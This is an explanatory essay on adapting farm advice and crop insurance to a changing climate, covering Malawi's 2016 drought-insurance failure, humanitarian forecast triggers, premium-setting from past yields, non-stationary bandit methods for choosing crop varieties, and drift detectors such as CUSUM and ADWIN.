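Shanker's main objection is that rain is only part of what a farmer needs to know. He wants the messages to include soil moisture, the dryness of the air, expected heat stress and how sensitive the crop is at its current stage. Saha, Prasanna and Ravikanth (2026), in *When the rains miss ‘Ashar’*, also criticize weak local advice and call for tools that work at the level of a field. A forecast for an area 200 km wide can't provide that detail.

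Shanker's objection matters more as the climate warms. The definition of onset uses fixed amounts of rain, such as 5 mm in ten days, as a sign that seedlings will survive. Soil dries faster in hotter, drier air, so the same rainfall may keep fewer seedlings alive. Some farmers who followed a blend's forecast would then sow too early even if it predicted the rain perfectly, and the blend's scores would not show the problem because they depend only on rainfall.

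## Crop insurance calculated from past seasons

In 2016 a computer model estimated that a drought in Malawi had affected almost no one, although the president had declared a state of emergency. Whether the government received an insurance payout depended on this estimate. The model's rainfall data was accurate, but its settings were for a type of maize that many farmers no longer grew.

The premium on crop insurance depends on how often and how badly harvests have failed in past seasons. In some policies, past seasons also affect the payout. A traditional insurer inspects the damage, while a parametric policy, the kind Malawi had, pays by a formula based on something easy to measure, such as rain. This is quicker and cheaper than inspection, but the formula's result can differ from the real loss, a danger insurers call basis risk.

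### Malawi's drought policy

Malawi bought insurance for the 2015–16 season from African Risk Capacity (ARC), an African Union agency whose insurance company sells policies to governments. The premium was $4.7 million and the maximum payout was $30 million, according to *The wrong model for resilience* (Reeves, 2017), a critical report for the charity ActionAid.

ARC's model, Africa RiskView, compares satellite estimates of rainfall for each ten-day period with the water that a reference crop needs between sowing and maturity. Where the crop has had less water than is normal for the area, the model uses fixed data on poverty and vulnerability to estimate how many people the drought has affected. It then converts that number into a cost, at about $42 a person for Malawi. The policy would pay about 27% of any cost above $58.58 million, which corresponds to 1.39 million people affected.

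The rains started late and stopped for weeks at a time. Midway through the season the model estimated that millions of people were affected, but heavy rain toward the end cut the estimate to 20,594, far too few for a payout. In May 2016 the government and UN agencies judged that 6.5 million people needed food aid. Their figure included everyone short of food, whereas the model is meant to isolate the effect of one season's drought, but this difference in scope can hardly explain a 300-fold gap.

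People who had seen the fields caught the error. e-Pact's *Independent Evaluation of the African Risk Capacity (ARC)* (2017), written for the UK government, describes how Malawi's coordinator and other members of the technical group refused to sign the end-of-season report in April. Checks in three districts supported them. A Malawian researcher then studied five districts and surveyed the whole country in August and September. The model assumed that farmers grew maize that matures in 120 to 140 days, but the varieties they had planted took 90 to 100 days on average.

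A three-week dry spell hit the faster maize as it flowered, and the rain that followed came too late to save it. The model assumed a slower maize, which would still have had time to benefit from that rain. When African Risk Capacity (2016) corrected the growing period, the modelled number of people affected rose to about 2 million. The agency issued an amended policy and announced a payout of about $8.1 million in November. The money arrived in January 2017, nine months after the disputed report. Malawi had planned for a payout in May so that food distribution could start by August.

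The payment covered about 2% of the estimated $395 million cost of the response. If the model had matched the official count of 6.5 million, Malawi would have received the full $30 million, still less than 8% of the cost.

### Changed seed, heat and a short benchmark

African Risk Capacity blamed the seed assumption and called the model itself robust. e-Pact concluded that the seed was a significant cause but probably not the only one, since the national survey found low yields for both fast- and slow-maturing varieties. The model also did not account for the season's actual temperatures, and 53% of farmers said heat had made the dry spells worse. It also left out the extra damage that a water shortage causes during flowering.

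Correcting the model's assumption about seed was enough to trigger a payout, so changes in farming can explain why the policy didn't pay. But the corrected figure was still less than a third of the official count. Heat explains part of the remaining gap, and so do two factors the model left out, high food prices and the previous year's poor harvest. No one has worked out how much each contributed, and a single El Niño season can't show how much of the gap was due to long-term warming.

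Farmers changed seed partly in response to the climate. They had been moving to faster-maturing varieties for at least four seasons. Expecting an El Niño drought, the government then advised them to plant fast-maturing maize and gave hybrid seed to about 1.8 million people, which made its drought insurance less accurate.

ARC said that data on the switch were not available when the technical group set up the model. Reeves replies that nobody should have been surprised, because officials and aid agencies had been promoting hybrid maize. He also cites an internal ARC analysis suggesting that the team's focus on reproducing past droughts was a more general cause. That focus could have hidden the problem, because a model can reproduce an old drought accurately using the seed farmers grew then, but a policy for the coming season has to be based on the seed they grow now.

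In *Risk Model Sensitivity & Robustness*, a short World Bank review that ARC requested, Bavandi (2017) changed the model's settings one at a time and reran it for 1984 to 2016. For Malawi, changing the crop's growing period had the largest effect. Most changes lowered the modelled losses, so a wrong setting could also lead to payouts that are too large. An insurer therefore can't correct for wrong settings by adding a constant margin to every result.

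The policy's rainfall benchmark had the opposite fault. It defined normal conditions by the median of the last five seasons, most of which had been dry, so the drought counted as abnormal in only two districts. A ten-year benchmark would have counted it as abnormal in more districts. A short window is reasonable for predicting next year's rain in a drying climate, but maize needs just as much water after a run of dry years. In Bavandi's tests, though, lengthening the benchmark usually changed Malawi's modelled losses much less than shortening the growing period did.

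ARC's insurance company rejected ActionAid's findings, according to VOA. Malawi did not renew its cover for the following season, but it later bought another drought policy from ARC and received $11.2 million after the 2024 drought, as AP's *Malawi receives an insurance payout of $11.2 million for El Nino-linked drought* (2024) reported.

### Who can overrule a trigger

Malawi's policy had no agreed procedure for disputing a result. The technical group could refuse to sign the report, but ARC's board decided whether to pay. One argument for this rigidity is that a payout the parties can renegotiate is slower and harder to price, and ARC had passed more than half of that season's drought risk to commercial reinsurers. The German government, one of ARC's main backers, said it did not want a precedent for negotiating payouts when the agreed conditions had not been met. Reeves suggests a reserve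 fund, with its own review process, for droughts that the model clearly misses.

The United Nations uses similar triggers to send aid before a food crisis develops. By mid-November 2025, its Central Emergency Response Fund had committed $124.7 million to 25 such plans in 20 countries, according to CERF (2025). For each plan, officials agree beforehand on a forecast threshold, a list of projects and usually an amount of funding. When the forecast reaches the threshold, the allocation process starts automatically. By early June 2026, with El Niño developing, five drought plans had reached their thresholds, in Chad, El Salvador, Guatemala, Honduras and Mauritania. Together they provide $21 million for 445,000 people, according to OCHA (2026), the UN's humanitarian office.

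People still control these triggers. According to CERF, the UN's Emergency Relief Coordinator endorses each plan for only two years at first, so officials have to look at it again. Guatemala's plan, approved in 2024, has an improved trigger for 2026–27, according to OCHA's *Anticipatory Action* (2026). However, Malawi's policy failed when it was brand new, so regular review is useful only if someone checks the right assumptions.

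In Mauritania, a government-led group must approve the forecast after it crosses the threshold and before any money is released, according to Anticipation Hub's *Mauritania activates its anticipatory action framework for drought*. This step can stop a false alarm. Some other plans have no fixed sum, so officials decide how much to release, according to Anticipation Hub's *Notes for Tables A1 A2 and A3*. In Malawi, where the trigger failed, someone needed the power to release money anyway. Grants outside the trigger system could serve this purpose. In June 2026, OCHA was preparing early allocations for high-risk countries that had no plan.

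Overruling a trigger also takes evidence from another source. *Using AI to Fight World Hunger* (Swanson, Curtis and colleagues, 2026) describes AI that automates triggers so that approved aid can start at once, and recommends developing safeguards alongside it. *AI can boost, not replace, early warning systems that predict hunger crises* (Button, 2026) gives an example of what automation can miss. FEWS NET, a famine early-warning network, tried to track livestock in East Africa from satellite images taken at noon, when cattle are hidden under trees. Button works for FEWS NET, which has an interest in defending its analysts, but the Malawi case supports the argument.

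Such evidence is becoming scarcer. Shah (2026) reported in *Statement From Dr. Rajiv J. Shah, President of The Rockefeller Foundation* that FEWS NET stopped providing data on Afghanistan, Somalia and Yemen in August 2026. Cuts to aid budgets are also creating pressure to save money by using AI in early-warning systems, according to the University of Maryland's *AI Can Help Predict Food Crises, but Experts Advise Caution*.

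### How many years should set a premium

Before expenses, a fair premium equals the average yearly payout. In the United States, a government agency sets the rates. According to a working paper by Liu and Ker, the agency has used records going back to the 1950s for policies that pay when a whole county's yield is low. For newer policies that cover small losses, it drops everything before 1991.

Analysts usually remove the trend from past yields, adjust for changes in the spread and then treat all the years as samples from one fixed distribution, as Liu and Ker explain in *Is There Too Much History in Historical Yield Data*. Removing the trend corrects the lag in the mean. But better seed and machinery may also have changed the distribution's shape, for instance by making moderate losses rarer without preventing the worst ones.

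Liu and Ker (2020), in *When Less Is More*, tested whether old yield data still help in setting insurance rates. They ran statistical tests for changes in the yield distribution and simulated a contest based on the US programme, in which private companies can retain a policy's risk or cede much of it to the government. In such a contest, the government sets rates from the full record, while a company calculates its own from recent years only, retains the policies it considers overpriced and cedes the rest. If the retained policies have lower losses per dollar of premium in years that neither side used, the shorter record has produced better rates. Liu and Ker concluded that insurers should drop old yields, even though this leaves a small sample for estimating rare losses.

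Premiums are sensitive to such changes because they depend on the tail of the distribution. Suppose an insurer guarantees a yield G on variety A, whose expected yield is μ with standard deviation s. If yields follow a bell curve, the fair premium is

$$s\left[\varphi(k) - k\,(1-\Phi(k))\right], \qquad k = \frac{\mu - G}{s}$$

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at k and Φ the area to the left of k. With s at 0.5 t/ha and the guarantee 1 t/ha below the expected yield, the premium is worth about 4 kg of grain per hectare. If a more variable climate raises s to 0.6, the premium rises to 12 kg. A 20% increase in the spread almost triples the price, and an insurer that averages over calmer decades would charge too little. Ignoring the trend would be worse. If the insurer set the guarantee 1 t/ha below the thirty-year mean, which is 0.78 t/ha too high, its expected payout would be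 about 107 kg.

### Why an insurer cannot simply forget

The best window for estimating variety A's mean was about six years, but a six-year record has a 74% chance of containing no example of a loss that happens once in twenty years on average. That chance is 21% for a thirty-year record and 5% for a sixty-year record. An insurer that had seen no such loss might set the premium near zero. Bavandi warns that estimates of extreme losses from even thirty years of data are unreliable.

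Old insurance claims also overstate the losses of farmers in general, according to AgRisk Management's *Actuarial Review of “Methodology Analysis for Weighting Historical Experience”*, written for the US agency. Few farmers bought insurance in the early years of the US programme, and those who did were more likely to have losses than those who didn't. The overstatement raises premiums, while leaving out a growing climate risk lowers them, so a premium can look about right because the two errors offset each other.

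### Giving old years unequal weight

That review criticised the agency for counting every year equally and backed a proposal to weight them differently. One version bases the weights on a longer weather record. In a 38-year record of claims, equal weighting gives the 2012 drought a weight of 1/38, but the weather record might show that such droughts come once in twenty years, or once in fifty. Suppose that claims were 50 cents per dollar insured in 2012 and averaged 5 cents in the other years. Equal weights give a premium of 6.2 cents. Treating the drought as a one-in-twenty-year event raises it to 7.3 cents, and treating it as one in fifty lowers it to 5.9.

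AgriLife Today's *Making crop insurance rates more accurate* (2022) points out that weather records are often much longer than records of yields or claims, especially for single farms. Weather records help show how unusual a bad year was. But if the climate is warming, a century of them understates how often hot years now occur.

The insurer can instead weight each year by how common its weather is today. If 6 of 30 past summers were hot but half of all summers now are, the hot years should have half the total weight, so each hot year gets 1/12 and each cool year 1/48. The insurer still uses all 30 harvests, but the estimate is only about as precise as one from 19 equally weighted years, a number found by dividing 1 by the sum of the squared weights.

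Weighting corrects for covariate shift but not for concept drift, such as when farmers in Malawi switched to maize that suffered more from the same dry spell. It also can't price a kind of season that had not occurred before, such as the warm December and wet spring that ruined France's wheat.

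## Choosing between options whose payoffs drift

An insurer gets another year of weather data whichever policies it sells. An adviser that recommends one crop variety a year gets harvest data only for the variety the farm planted. While the farm grows variety A, the adviser gets no evidence of whether variety B has become better or worse.

Mathematicians call this the multi-armed bandit problem, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. A player repeatedly picks one of several machines, sees only that machine's payout and tries to win as much as possible in total. The player has to balance using the machine that looks best (exploitation) against trying the others to learn more about them (exploration). If the payoffs drift, what the player knows about an unused machine goes out of date.

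### The upper-confidence rule

A standard solution is to give each option the benefit of the doubt. The best-known version, UCB-1 (for "upper confidence bound"), works as follows:

1. Try each option once.
2. In each later round t, work out an index for every option i:

$$U_i = \bar{x}_i + R\sqrt{\frac{\xi \ln t}{N_i}}$$

3. Choose the option with the highest index, record its payoff and go back to step 2.

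Here x̄ is the option's average payoff so far, N the number of times the player has chosen it, R the range of possible payoffs and ξ a constant of about ½. The second term allows for uncertainty. It shrinks each time the player chooses the option and grows slowly while the player chooses others. An option can therefore have the highest index because its average payoff is high or because the player knows little about it.

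*On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (Garivier and Moulines, 2008) analysed two versions for changing payoffs. The sliding-window version computes x̄ and N from the last W rounds only, and replaces ln t with ln W once t exceeds W. If the player has not chosen an option in the last W rounds, its N is zero and its allowance is infinite, so the rule must try it again.

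The discounted version keeps every round but multiplies its weight by a factor γ, slightly below 1, for each round that has passed since:

$$\bar{x}_i = \frac{\sum_s \gamma^{\,t-s} x_s}{\sum_s \gamma^{\,t-s}}$$

The sums cover the rounds s in which the player chose option i, and the denominator replaces N. The allowance is twice as large as in the other versions.

### The two varieties

Suppose first that there is no noise and the adviser knows B yields 7.0 t/ha. The adviser then needs no allowance and simply compares averages. B becomes the better choice in year 21. An adviser that averages all of A's harvests since year 0 doesn't switch until year 41, and the farm loses 10.5 t/ha over those twenty years. With the six-year window, the switch comes in year 24 and the loss is 0.3 t/ha. Averaging all of A's harvests with a discount factor of 0.71 per year gives the same result. With a long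 record, this discounted average has the same lag as the six-year window and, if there is noise, the same variance.

In practice the adviser would have to learn about B too, so it needs the allowance, which depends heavily on R. If R is the full range of possible yields, perhaps 10 t/ha, the allowance for three harvests in a six-year window is 5.5 t/ha. That is much larger than the difference between the varieties, so the farm plants them about equally often. For bell-curve noise, R can instead be twice the standard deviation, which is 1 t/ha here.

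With R at 1 t/ha, ξ at ½ and every harvest equal to its expected value, the sliding-window rule plants B in years 1, 8, 13, 15, 19 and 20, then alternates between A and B for a while. From year 26 it mostly plants B, returning to A in years 30, 32 and 39. By the end of year 40 the farm has lost 4.7 t/ha, a little under half of it from trying B too early and the rest from planting A too late. The rule then tries A again every seven years, and each try loses more because A keeps getting worse. The farm loses 1.3 t/ha this way in year 46 and 1.65 t/ha in year 53.

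### Why the rule keeps retrying

Those late trials of A seem wasteful only to someone who knows that A never improves, and the rule doesn't include that information. Without it, trials are the only protection against missing an improvement, because the farm's harvests show when a variety it is growing gets worse, but its records don't show when a variety nobody is growing gets better.

Garivier and Moulines proved that a rule that loses very little when payoffs stay fixed can lose heavily when they change. If a rule loses a total of L over T rounds when nothing changes, then, within broad limits on how often it tries the worst option, there is a similar problem in which that option becomes the best for a while and the rule's expected total loss is at least a constant times T/L. For UCB-1, L grows only as log T, so its loss after a change can be of order T/log T, which is nearly as bad as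 if it never adapted to the change. Any rule's loss is at least of order √T in one of the two cases.

They also ran a simulation of 10,000 rounds with three options. The third paid out 40% of the time, then 90% between rounds 3,000 and 5,000, then 40% again. UCB-1 detected the improvement quickly because it had seldom tried the third option, so that option's allowance for uncertainty was still large. When the payoff fell back, the option's average included many good rounds, so UCB-1 took a very long time to return to the best option. An adviser that averages all of A's harvests is slow to react for the same reason.

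The farmer who pays for a trial may not be the one who benefits from it. *Incentivized Exploration of Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits* (Chakraborty and Chen, 2024) studies a planner who pays people to try an option that doesn't look best. The payment equals the difference between the two estimated payoffs, which for B in year 1 would be worth about 1 t/ha of grain. Both the loss and the total payments can grow more slowly than the number of rounds, even if people who are paid report better results than they had, as long as the total change in payoffs is limited. A weighed harvest is harder to inflate than a product review, but a farmer might still bias the result by planting a paid trial in the best field.

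Less noise makes trials more informative, but it doesn't remove the need for them. Zhang (2026), in *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits*, distinguishes the loss due to estimating payoffs from the loss due to monitoring options that may improve unobserved, and shows that low noise reduces only the loss from estimation.

### The variation budget

How small can the loss be if the payoffs may change in any way at all? Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, answered this by limiting only the total amount of change. Write μ for an option's expected payoff, on a scale from 0 to 1. Their variation budget V is an upper limit on the sum, over all rounds, of the largest change in any option's expected payoff:

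$$\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \max_i \left|\mu_{i,t+1} - \mu_{i,t}\right| \le V$$

The change can be gradual, or it can come in a few jumps. For a fixed number of options, the smallest worst-case regret that any rule can guarantee is then of order

$$V^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}$$

To show that no rule can do better, Besbes and colleagues imagine an opponent who divides the T rounds into batches of length D. At the start of each batch, the opponent picks an option at random and makes it better than the others by a small amount ε. It takes about 1/ε² tries to tell apart two options that differ by ε. If ε is about 1/√D, the batch ends before the player can reliably tell which option is better, so the player loses about ε per round, or √D per batch. Nothing learned in one batch helps in the next, so over T/D batches the loss adds up to T/√D.

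Shorter batches hurt the player more, but they use up more of the budget. With batches of D rounds, the opponent makes T/D changes of size 1/√D, so the total change is T/D^(3/2), which can't exceed the budget V. The shortest batch the budget allows is therefore (T/V)^(2/3) rounds long, and substituting this for D in T/√D gives V^(1/3)T^(2/3).

A simple strategy nearly matches this limit. It runs a standard algorithm called EXP3, which chooses options at random but favors those that have given high payoffs. About every (T/V)^(2/3) rounds, the strategy erases everything the algorithm has learned. Wei and Srivastava (2021), in *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits*, prove that periodic resets and two methods that phase out old data gradually, sliding windows and discounting, all reach the best possible rate if the player knows V.

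#### Steady drift uses up any fixed budget

If V stays the same as T grows, the average loss per round falls toward zero. But this assumes that change becomes rarer or slower over time. A variety that loses v every year uses up a budget of about vT, and the formula becomes

$$(vT)^{1/3}\,T^{2/3} = v^{1/3}\,T$$

The guaranteed loss per round is now of order v^(1/3), however long the player has been learning. Besbes and colleagues point out that with a budget proportional to T, no player can guarantee an average payoff that approaches the best possible. In their simulations, the total loss grew roughly as T^0.70 when the budget was fixed and as T^1.00 when the budget grew as T^0.9.

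The best window in this theory is about v^(−2/3) rounds, the same power of the drift rate as for the simple forecast of A's yield. Applying the opponent's argument to the farm, with noise of 0.5 t/ha and an average change of 0.05 t/ha a year, gives batches of 4.6 years and a difference of 0.23 t/ha between the varieties. The worst case is therefore a farm where the better variety changes at random every four or five years and the difference between the varieties is too small to detect in that time.

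### When the drift rate is unknown

Choosing the window requires knowing V, which depends on the future. Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2019), in *Learning to Optimize under Non-Stationarity*, treat the choice of window as a second bandit problem. Their method, bandit-over-bandit, divides the T rounds into blocks of about √T rounds and uses a short list of window lengths, from one round to the whole block. At the start of each block, EXP3 picks a window from the list. The sliding-window rule restarts with that window, and EXP3 uses its total payoff for the block to evaluate the choice.

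Their first analysis gave a loss of order V^(1/4)T^(3/4). In *Hedging the Drift* (2019), a longer version of the work, they improve this to V^(1/3)T^(2/3) + T^(3/4). The second term is the price of not knowing V. It matters when there is little change, but for steady drift over a long enough time it is smaller than the first. (Strictly, their analysis assumes that V grows more slowly than T, which rules out a constant yearly decline.)

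The method is a poor fit for a farm. Thirty-six years would give six blocks of six years, and EXP3 would have to choose between windows of one, two or six years by comparing six block totals. Each total would have weather noise of about 1.2 t/ha, so EXP3's choices would be close to random. Cheung and colleagues' simulations in the first paper start at 30,000 rounds.

#### Overlapping runs and restarts

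*Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge* (Wei and Luo, 2021) introduced a method called MASTER that removes the extra term. It starts many copies of an ordinary bandit algorithm at random times, with scheduled lengths of 1, 2, 4, 8 rounds and so on. When copies overlap, the shortest one makes the decision and the others pause. A new copy has no history, so it tries all the options again, including those that a long-running copy has stopped choosing. Short copies can detect large changes quickly, and long ones can detect small changes.

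MASTER runs two tests after each round and restarts from scratch if either fails. One checks whether a copy has earned clearly more than the algorithm's upper estimate of the best payoff, which means some option has improved. The other checks whether earnings have fallen clearly short of predictions, which means a favoured option has got worse, as A does. The method reaches the best possible rate without information about how much or how often the payoffs change.

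That guarantee involves very large constants. In *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?*, Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024) showed that neither test can trigger a restart unless the problem lasts at least 1.24 billion rounds, because the thresholds are so cautious. With two options and the settings that Wei and Luo propose, the minimum is 143 billion. A million farms, each supplying one harvest a year, would take 143,000 years to reach it. On shorter problems, the method only restarts at random. In simulations with abrupt changes, Gerogiannis and colleagues got better results from methods that use standard statistical tests for change.

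Such tests may also cope with some kinds of gradual change. *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (2026) experimentally compared a rule that restarts after detecting a change with a discounted rule that was given the true amount of variation. When the drift was slowest, the discounted rule lost 7.3 times as much as the restarting rule in one type of problem and 3.4 times as much in another. The restarting rule probably did better because slow drift looks stationary over its recent observations, so it can keep more data between restarts. With faster drift, its estimates can become inaccurate before the detector has enough evidence to restart. The detector's theoretical guarantees cover only abrupt changes.

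In some problems, not knowing the amount of change unavoidably leads to worse results. Zhang studies a noise-free case in which an option may improve once. A rule that seldom tries the other options does very well if nothing changes but badly if something does. No single rule can match, for every amount of change, a rule designed for that amount. For some amount of change, it must fall short by a factor that grows at least as fast as the fourth root of the number of rounds per option. This doesn't contradict Wei and Luo, whose guarantee allows for a loss of order √T even when nothing changes.

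### Smooth, falling and trending payoffs

The worst-case argument assumes an opponent that keeps changing which option is best, but in a warming climate the yields of A and B cross only once. Each further year of decline makes the choice between them easier, yet it also adds to the budget V. V therefore grows forever, even though a six-year window solves the problem with a total loss of 0.3 t/ha if B's yield is known.

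Jia, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Smooth Non-Stationary Bandits*, argue that the variation budget "may be too pessimistic" because it allows sudden jumps. Ruling out jumps does not help if the slope can still change abruptly, since the worst-case loss is still of order T^(2/3). If the slope must also change gradually, the best achievable loss falls to T^(3/5), apart from logarithmic factors. Suk (2024), in *Adaptive Smooth Non-Stationary Bandits*, extends this result to every degree of smoothness, with rates that approach √T, the rate for stationary payoffs, as smoothness increases. Suk also shows that one algorithm can achieve all these rates without knowing how smooth the change is.

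These rates assume that the change per round shrinks as T grows, which isn't true of a steady yearly decline. Both papers describe the payoffs as a curve over the whole period and scale that curve to fit T rounds, so doubling T halves the change per round. If A loses 0.05 t/ha every year, the curve instead becomes steeper as T grows, and the formula for a curve with a limited slope again gives v^(1/3)T.

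Another part of Suk's analysis is more useful here, and builds on earlier work that ignores any change that doesn't affect the decision. An option counts as unsafe once its total shortfall over some stretch of n rounds reaches √(Kn), where K is the number of options. A "significant shift" happens only when every option has become unsafe since the last shift. With payoffs measured in units of the weather noise, B is unsafe from the first year because A is so much better, and A becomes unsafe in year 29. After that B is always the better choice, so there is exactly one significant shift, however long the adviser runs. The corresponding guarantee grows as √T, apart from logarithmic factors, even though V grows in proportion to T.

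#### Payoffs that only fall

Researchers call payoffs that can only decline "rotting". This strong assumption removes most of the need for trials, because a neglected option can't have improved. Its old average is still an upper limit on its current payoff, apart from noise. Once the adviser has switched from A to B, it never has to try A again, so it avoids the trials in years 39, 46 and 53, each of which would lose more payoff than the one before.

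The assumption that yields only fall also makes the window easier to choose. Apart from noise, the average over any window is then at least as high as the current yield, so each window's average plus its allowance for noise is a valid upper limit on that yield. The adviser can use the lowest of these limits even if v is unknown. But if breeders release better seed for A, the adviser's own records will never show the improvement.

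#### Payoffs with a trend

Without noise, an adviser that fits a straight line to A's payoffs switches in year 21 and loses nothing. *Rising Rested MAB with Linear Drift* (2025) applies this approach to rising payoffs. Its algorithm tries each option 2M times, subtracts the average of the first M payoffs from that of the last M, and divides by M to get the slope. It then projects each option's payoffs to the end of the period and sticks with the one with the highest projected total.

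With thirty harvests of A, this slope estimate has a standard error of 0.012 t/ha a year, small enough to detect a decline of 0.05. With six harvests, the standard error is 0.14, nearly three times the decline. The algorithm also assumes that an option changes only when someone uses it, as a skill improves with practice. But A's yield falls whether or not the farm plants it, so a projection for A has to use calendar years rather than harvests.

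*Flow-Corrected Thompson Sampling for Non-Stationary Contextual Bandits* (2026) keeps updating the slope instead of fixing it at the start. Thompson sampling chooses each option with the probability that it is the best one, given the data so far. The corrected version estimates each option's drift from a window of recent data and uses it to adjust old payoffs to the present. With an estimated decline of 0.05 t/ha a year, a ten-year-old harvest of 7.6 t/ha would count as 7.1. Errors in the slope have a larger effect on older harvests. The slope estimate needs recent harvests of the same variety, so after a switch to B, the adviser could no longer update its estimate for A.

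A regression that relates yield to features such as heat tolerance or days to maturity can reduce this problem, because a harvest of one variety then provides information about the others. In this model, the regression's coefficients drift. *Revisiting Weighted Strategy for Non-stationary Parametric Bandits and MDPs* (2026) gives a simpler analysis of discounting for such models and reaches the same guarantee as the best earlier discounted method. Wei and Luo note that a technical error led several earlier papers on these models to claim the optimal rate, and that the corrected rate was worse.

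### One harvest a year

Most of these results describe how the loss grows when T is very large. For T = 10,000, the rates T^(2/3), T^(3/5) and T^(1/2) are 464, 251 and 100, so smoothness matters. For T = 30, they are 9.7, 7.7 and 5.5, and the omitted constants could easily reverse the order.

The guarantees are also too loose to separate good advice from bad over a farmer's lifetime. If payoffs are scaled so that 10 t/ha counts as 1, then with two varieties even the stationary rate √(KT) allows a loss of 91 t/ha over 41 years. Without using any data, a farmer could plant A every year from year 0 to year 40 and lose 10.5 t/ha, or plant B every year and lose the same amount.

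A farm would gain most by growing both varieties every year, which avoids the bandit problem because the farm always has a harvest of each to compare. Suppose it plants a tenth of its land with the variety that the adviser doesn't recommend, and the adviser compares six-year averages. Ignoring noise, the farm loses 2.3 t/ha by the end of year 40, half as much as with the sliding-window rule. If weather affects the two varieties in similar ways, comparing them in the same season also cancels much of the noise. Neighbours and public trial stations can supply the same information with a smaller loss to the farm, if their soil and climate are similar enough.

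## Alarms for slow change

A farm that grows some of each variety every year gives its adviser a record of its forecast errors. A drift detector can monitor these errors and raise an alarm when they change. Engineers designed most detectors for data streams with thousands of observations and a sudden change, whereas the adviser sees only one harvest a year and has to detect a decline with no clear beginning.

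### Inputs, errors and the calendar

A detector can monitor the model's inputs, its errors or the time since its training. Inputs such as temperature are plentiful and available long before the harvest. For image and language models, engineers often monitor a summary of each input, such as the model's confidence in its answer. But monitoring inputs can miss concept drift, which may leave them unchanged, and can raise alarms about changes that don't make the forecast worse.

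Errors show directly whether the forecast is getting worse, but measuring them requires labels, which can arrive late. In *DT-GOL*, Wang and You (2026) give the example of doctors who collect data on surgical patients every day but need weeks to confirm whether a patient has recovered or has complications. If conditions change in the meantime, the model keeps learning from labels that describe the old conditions. Wang and You call this period the "blind adaptation zone". The delay does limited damage when drift is slow. For example, if harvest reports arrived a year late, the six-year mean of variety A would be 0.23 t/ha too high instead of 0.18.

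The adviser can schedule retraining by date, without detecting the change, if the rate of change from field trials elsewhere is right. If those trials show that warming reduces A's yield by about 0.05 t/ha a year, a forecast that nobody has updated for five years is probably 0.25 t/ha less accurate than when it was new.

### Adding up small shortfalls

The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, looks for a small error that persists. After each harvest y, the adviser updates a running total:

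$$S_t = \max\left(0,\; S_{t-1} + (m - y_t) - k\right)$$

Here m is the normal yield and k is an allowance for ordinary bad luck. A harvest that falls short of m by more than k raises the total, and a better one lowers it, though never below zero. The adviser raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold h.

Suppose the adviser knows that A's normal yield is 8.0 t/ha and uses common settings, with k at half a standard deviation (0.25 t/ha) and h at four standard deviations (2 t/ha). If nothing changes, false alarms occur about once every 340 years. Under A's decline, ignoring noise, the total starts to grow in year 6 and passes the threshold in year 14, when A's yield has fallen by 0.70 t/ha.

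In practice the adviser has to estimate m. If it uses the first six harvests, which already include some of the decline, the alarm comes in year 16. Noise in that estimate, typically 0.2 t/ha, moves the alarm four years earlier or later.

To detect a slow decline, the adviser also has to compare new harvests with something fixed and add up those errors. A six-year mean follows A downward and stays only 0.18 t/ha too high. That is less than the allowance, so the total keeps falling back to zero and the alarm may never come. With a forecast that adapts better, even less of the drift would show up in the errors.

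### Why neighbouring windows miss a slow decline

ADWIN, short for "adaptive windowing", is one of the best-known detectors. Engineers usually apply it to a model's errors, but it works on any values scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

1. Add the newest value to the window.
2. Split the window at every possible point into an older and a newer part, and compare their averages.
3. If the averages differ by more than ε at any split, report a change and drop the oldest values until no split exceeds the threshold.
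4. Otherwise keep everything and wait for the next value.

The threshold is

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2m}\,\ln\frac{4W}{\delta}}, \qquad m = \frac{n_1 n_2}{n_1 + n_2}$$

where n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the two parts, W is the length of the whole window, and δ sets the tolerance for false alarms. It holds for any distribution of values between 0 and 1, which makes it very demanding on short records. If yields can range from 0 to 10 t/ha and δ is 0.05, the two halves of a thirty-year record must differ by 7.2 t/ha. A's differ by 0.75. ADWIN would report the decline after about 145 harvests, when A would be yielding less than 1 t/ha. A version that uses the measured variance is less strict but would still need decades.

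ADWIN's window can at least grow, but many detectors compare two short windows of fixed length, one with the latest values and one with those just before them. The midpoints of two adjacent five-year windows are only five years apart, so A's average differs between the windows by 0.25 t/ha, which is less than the noise. The table shows the differences, in t/ha, that several comparisons would give after 20 harvests.

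| Comparison | Expected decline | Noise | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last 5 harvests with the 5 before them | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.8 |
| Last 10 with the first 10 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 2.2 |
| Last 5 with the first 5 | 0.75 | 0.32 | 2.4 |
| Start and end of a line fitted to all 20 | 0.95 | 0.37 | 2.6 |

The comparison in the top row would be just as weak after a hundred years, because both windows move along with the decline.

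*The Window Dilemma* (Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl, 2026) illustrates the same effect with a variable whose average climbs steadily from 0 to 10. Many detectors split the record in the middle, which gives averages of about 2.5 and 7.5, a difference of only half the total change. If the split is moved toward one end, the shorter segment's average is closer to the value at that end, but the longer segment's average is further from the value at the other.

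Published tests of detectors are of little use for judging how they perform on drift this slow. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* compares 15 methods on artificial streams of 40,000 observations. Each "gradual" change takes 1,000 observations, or a thousand years of data for a farm that harvests once a year. The stream then settles into a new stable state.

### Waiting for proof

The fitted line makes the best use of the harvests, so it gives a fair idea of how long proof takes. With N harvests, the estimated yearly decline has a standard error of

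$$s\sqrt{\frac{12}{N(N^2-1)}}$$

For A, the true decline reaches two standard errors, the usual threshold for statistical significance, when N(N²−1) = 4,800, or after about 17 harvests. By then, the expected yield has fallen by 0.85 t/ha, but noise still keeps the estimated decline below the threshold about half the time. The chance of exceeding it is 14% after 10 harvests, 84% after 22 and 95% after 25.

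In the running example, this happens to be just soon enough, because A still yields 7.15 t/ha in year 17, slightly more than B. But if B yielded 7.5 t/ha, it would be the better choice after year 10, and a farm that waited until after its seventeenth harvest to switch would lose about 1 t/ha in total.

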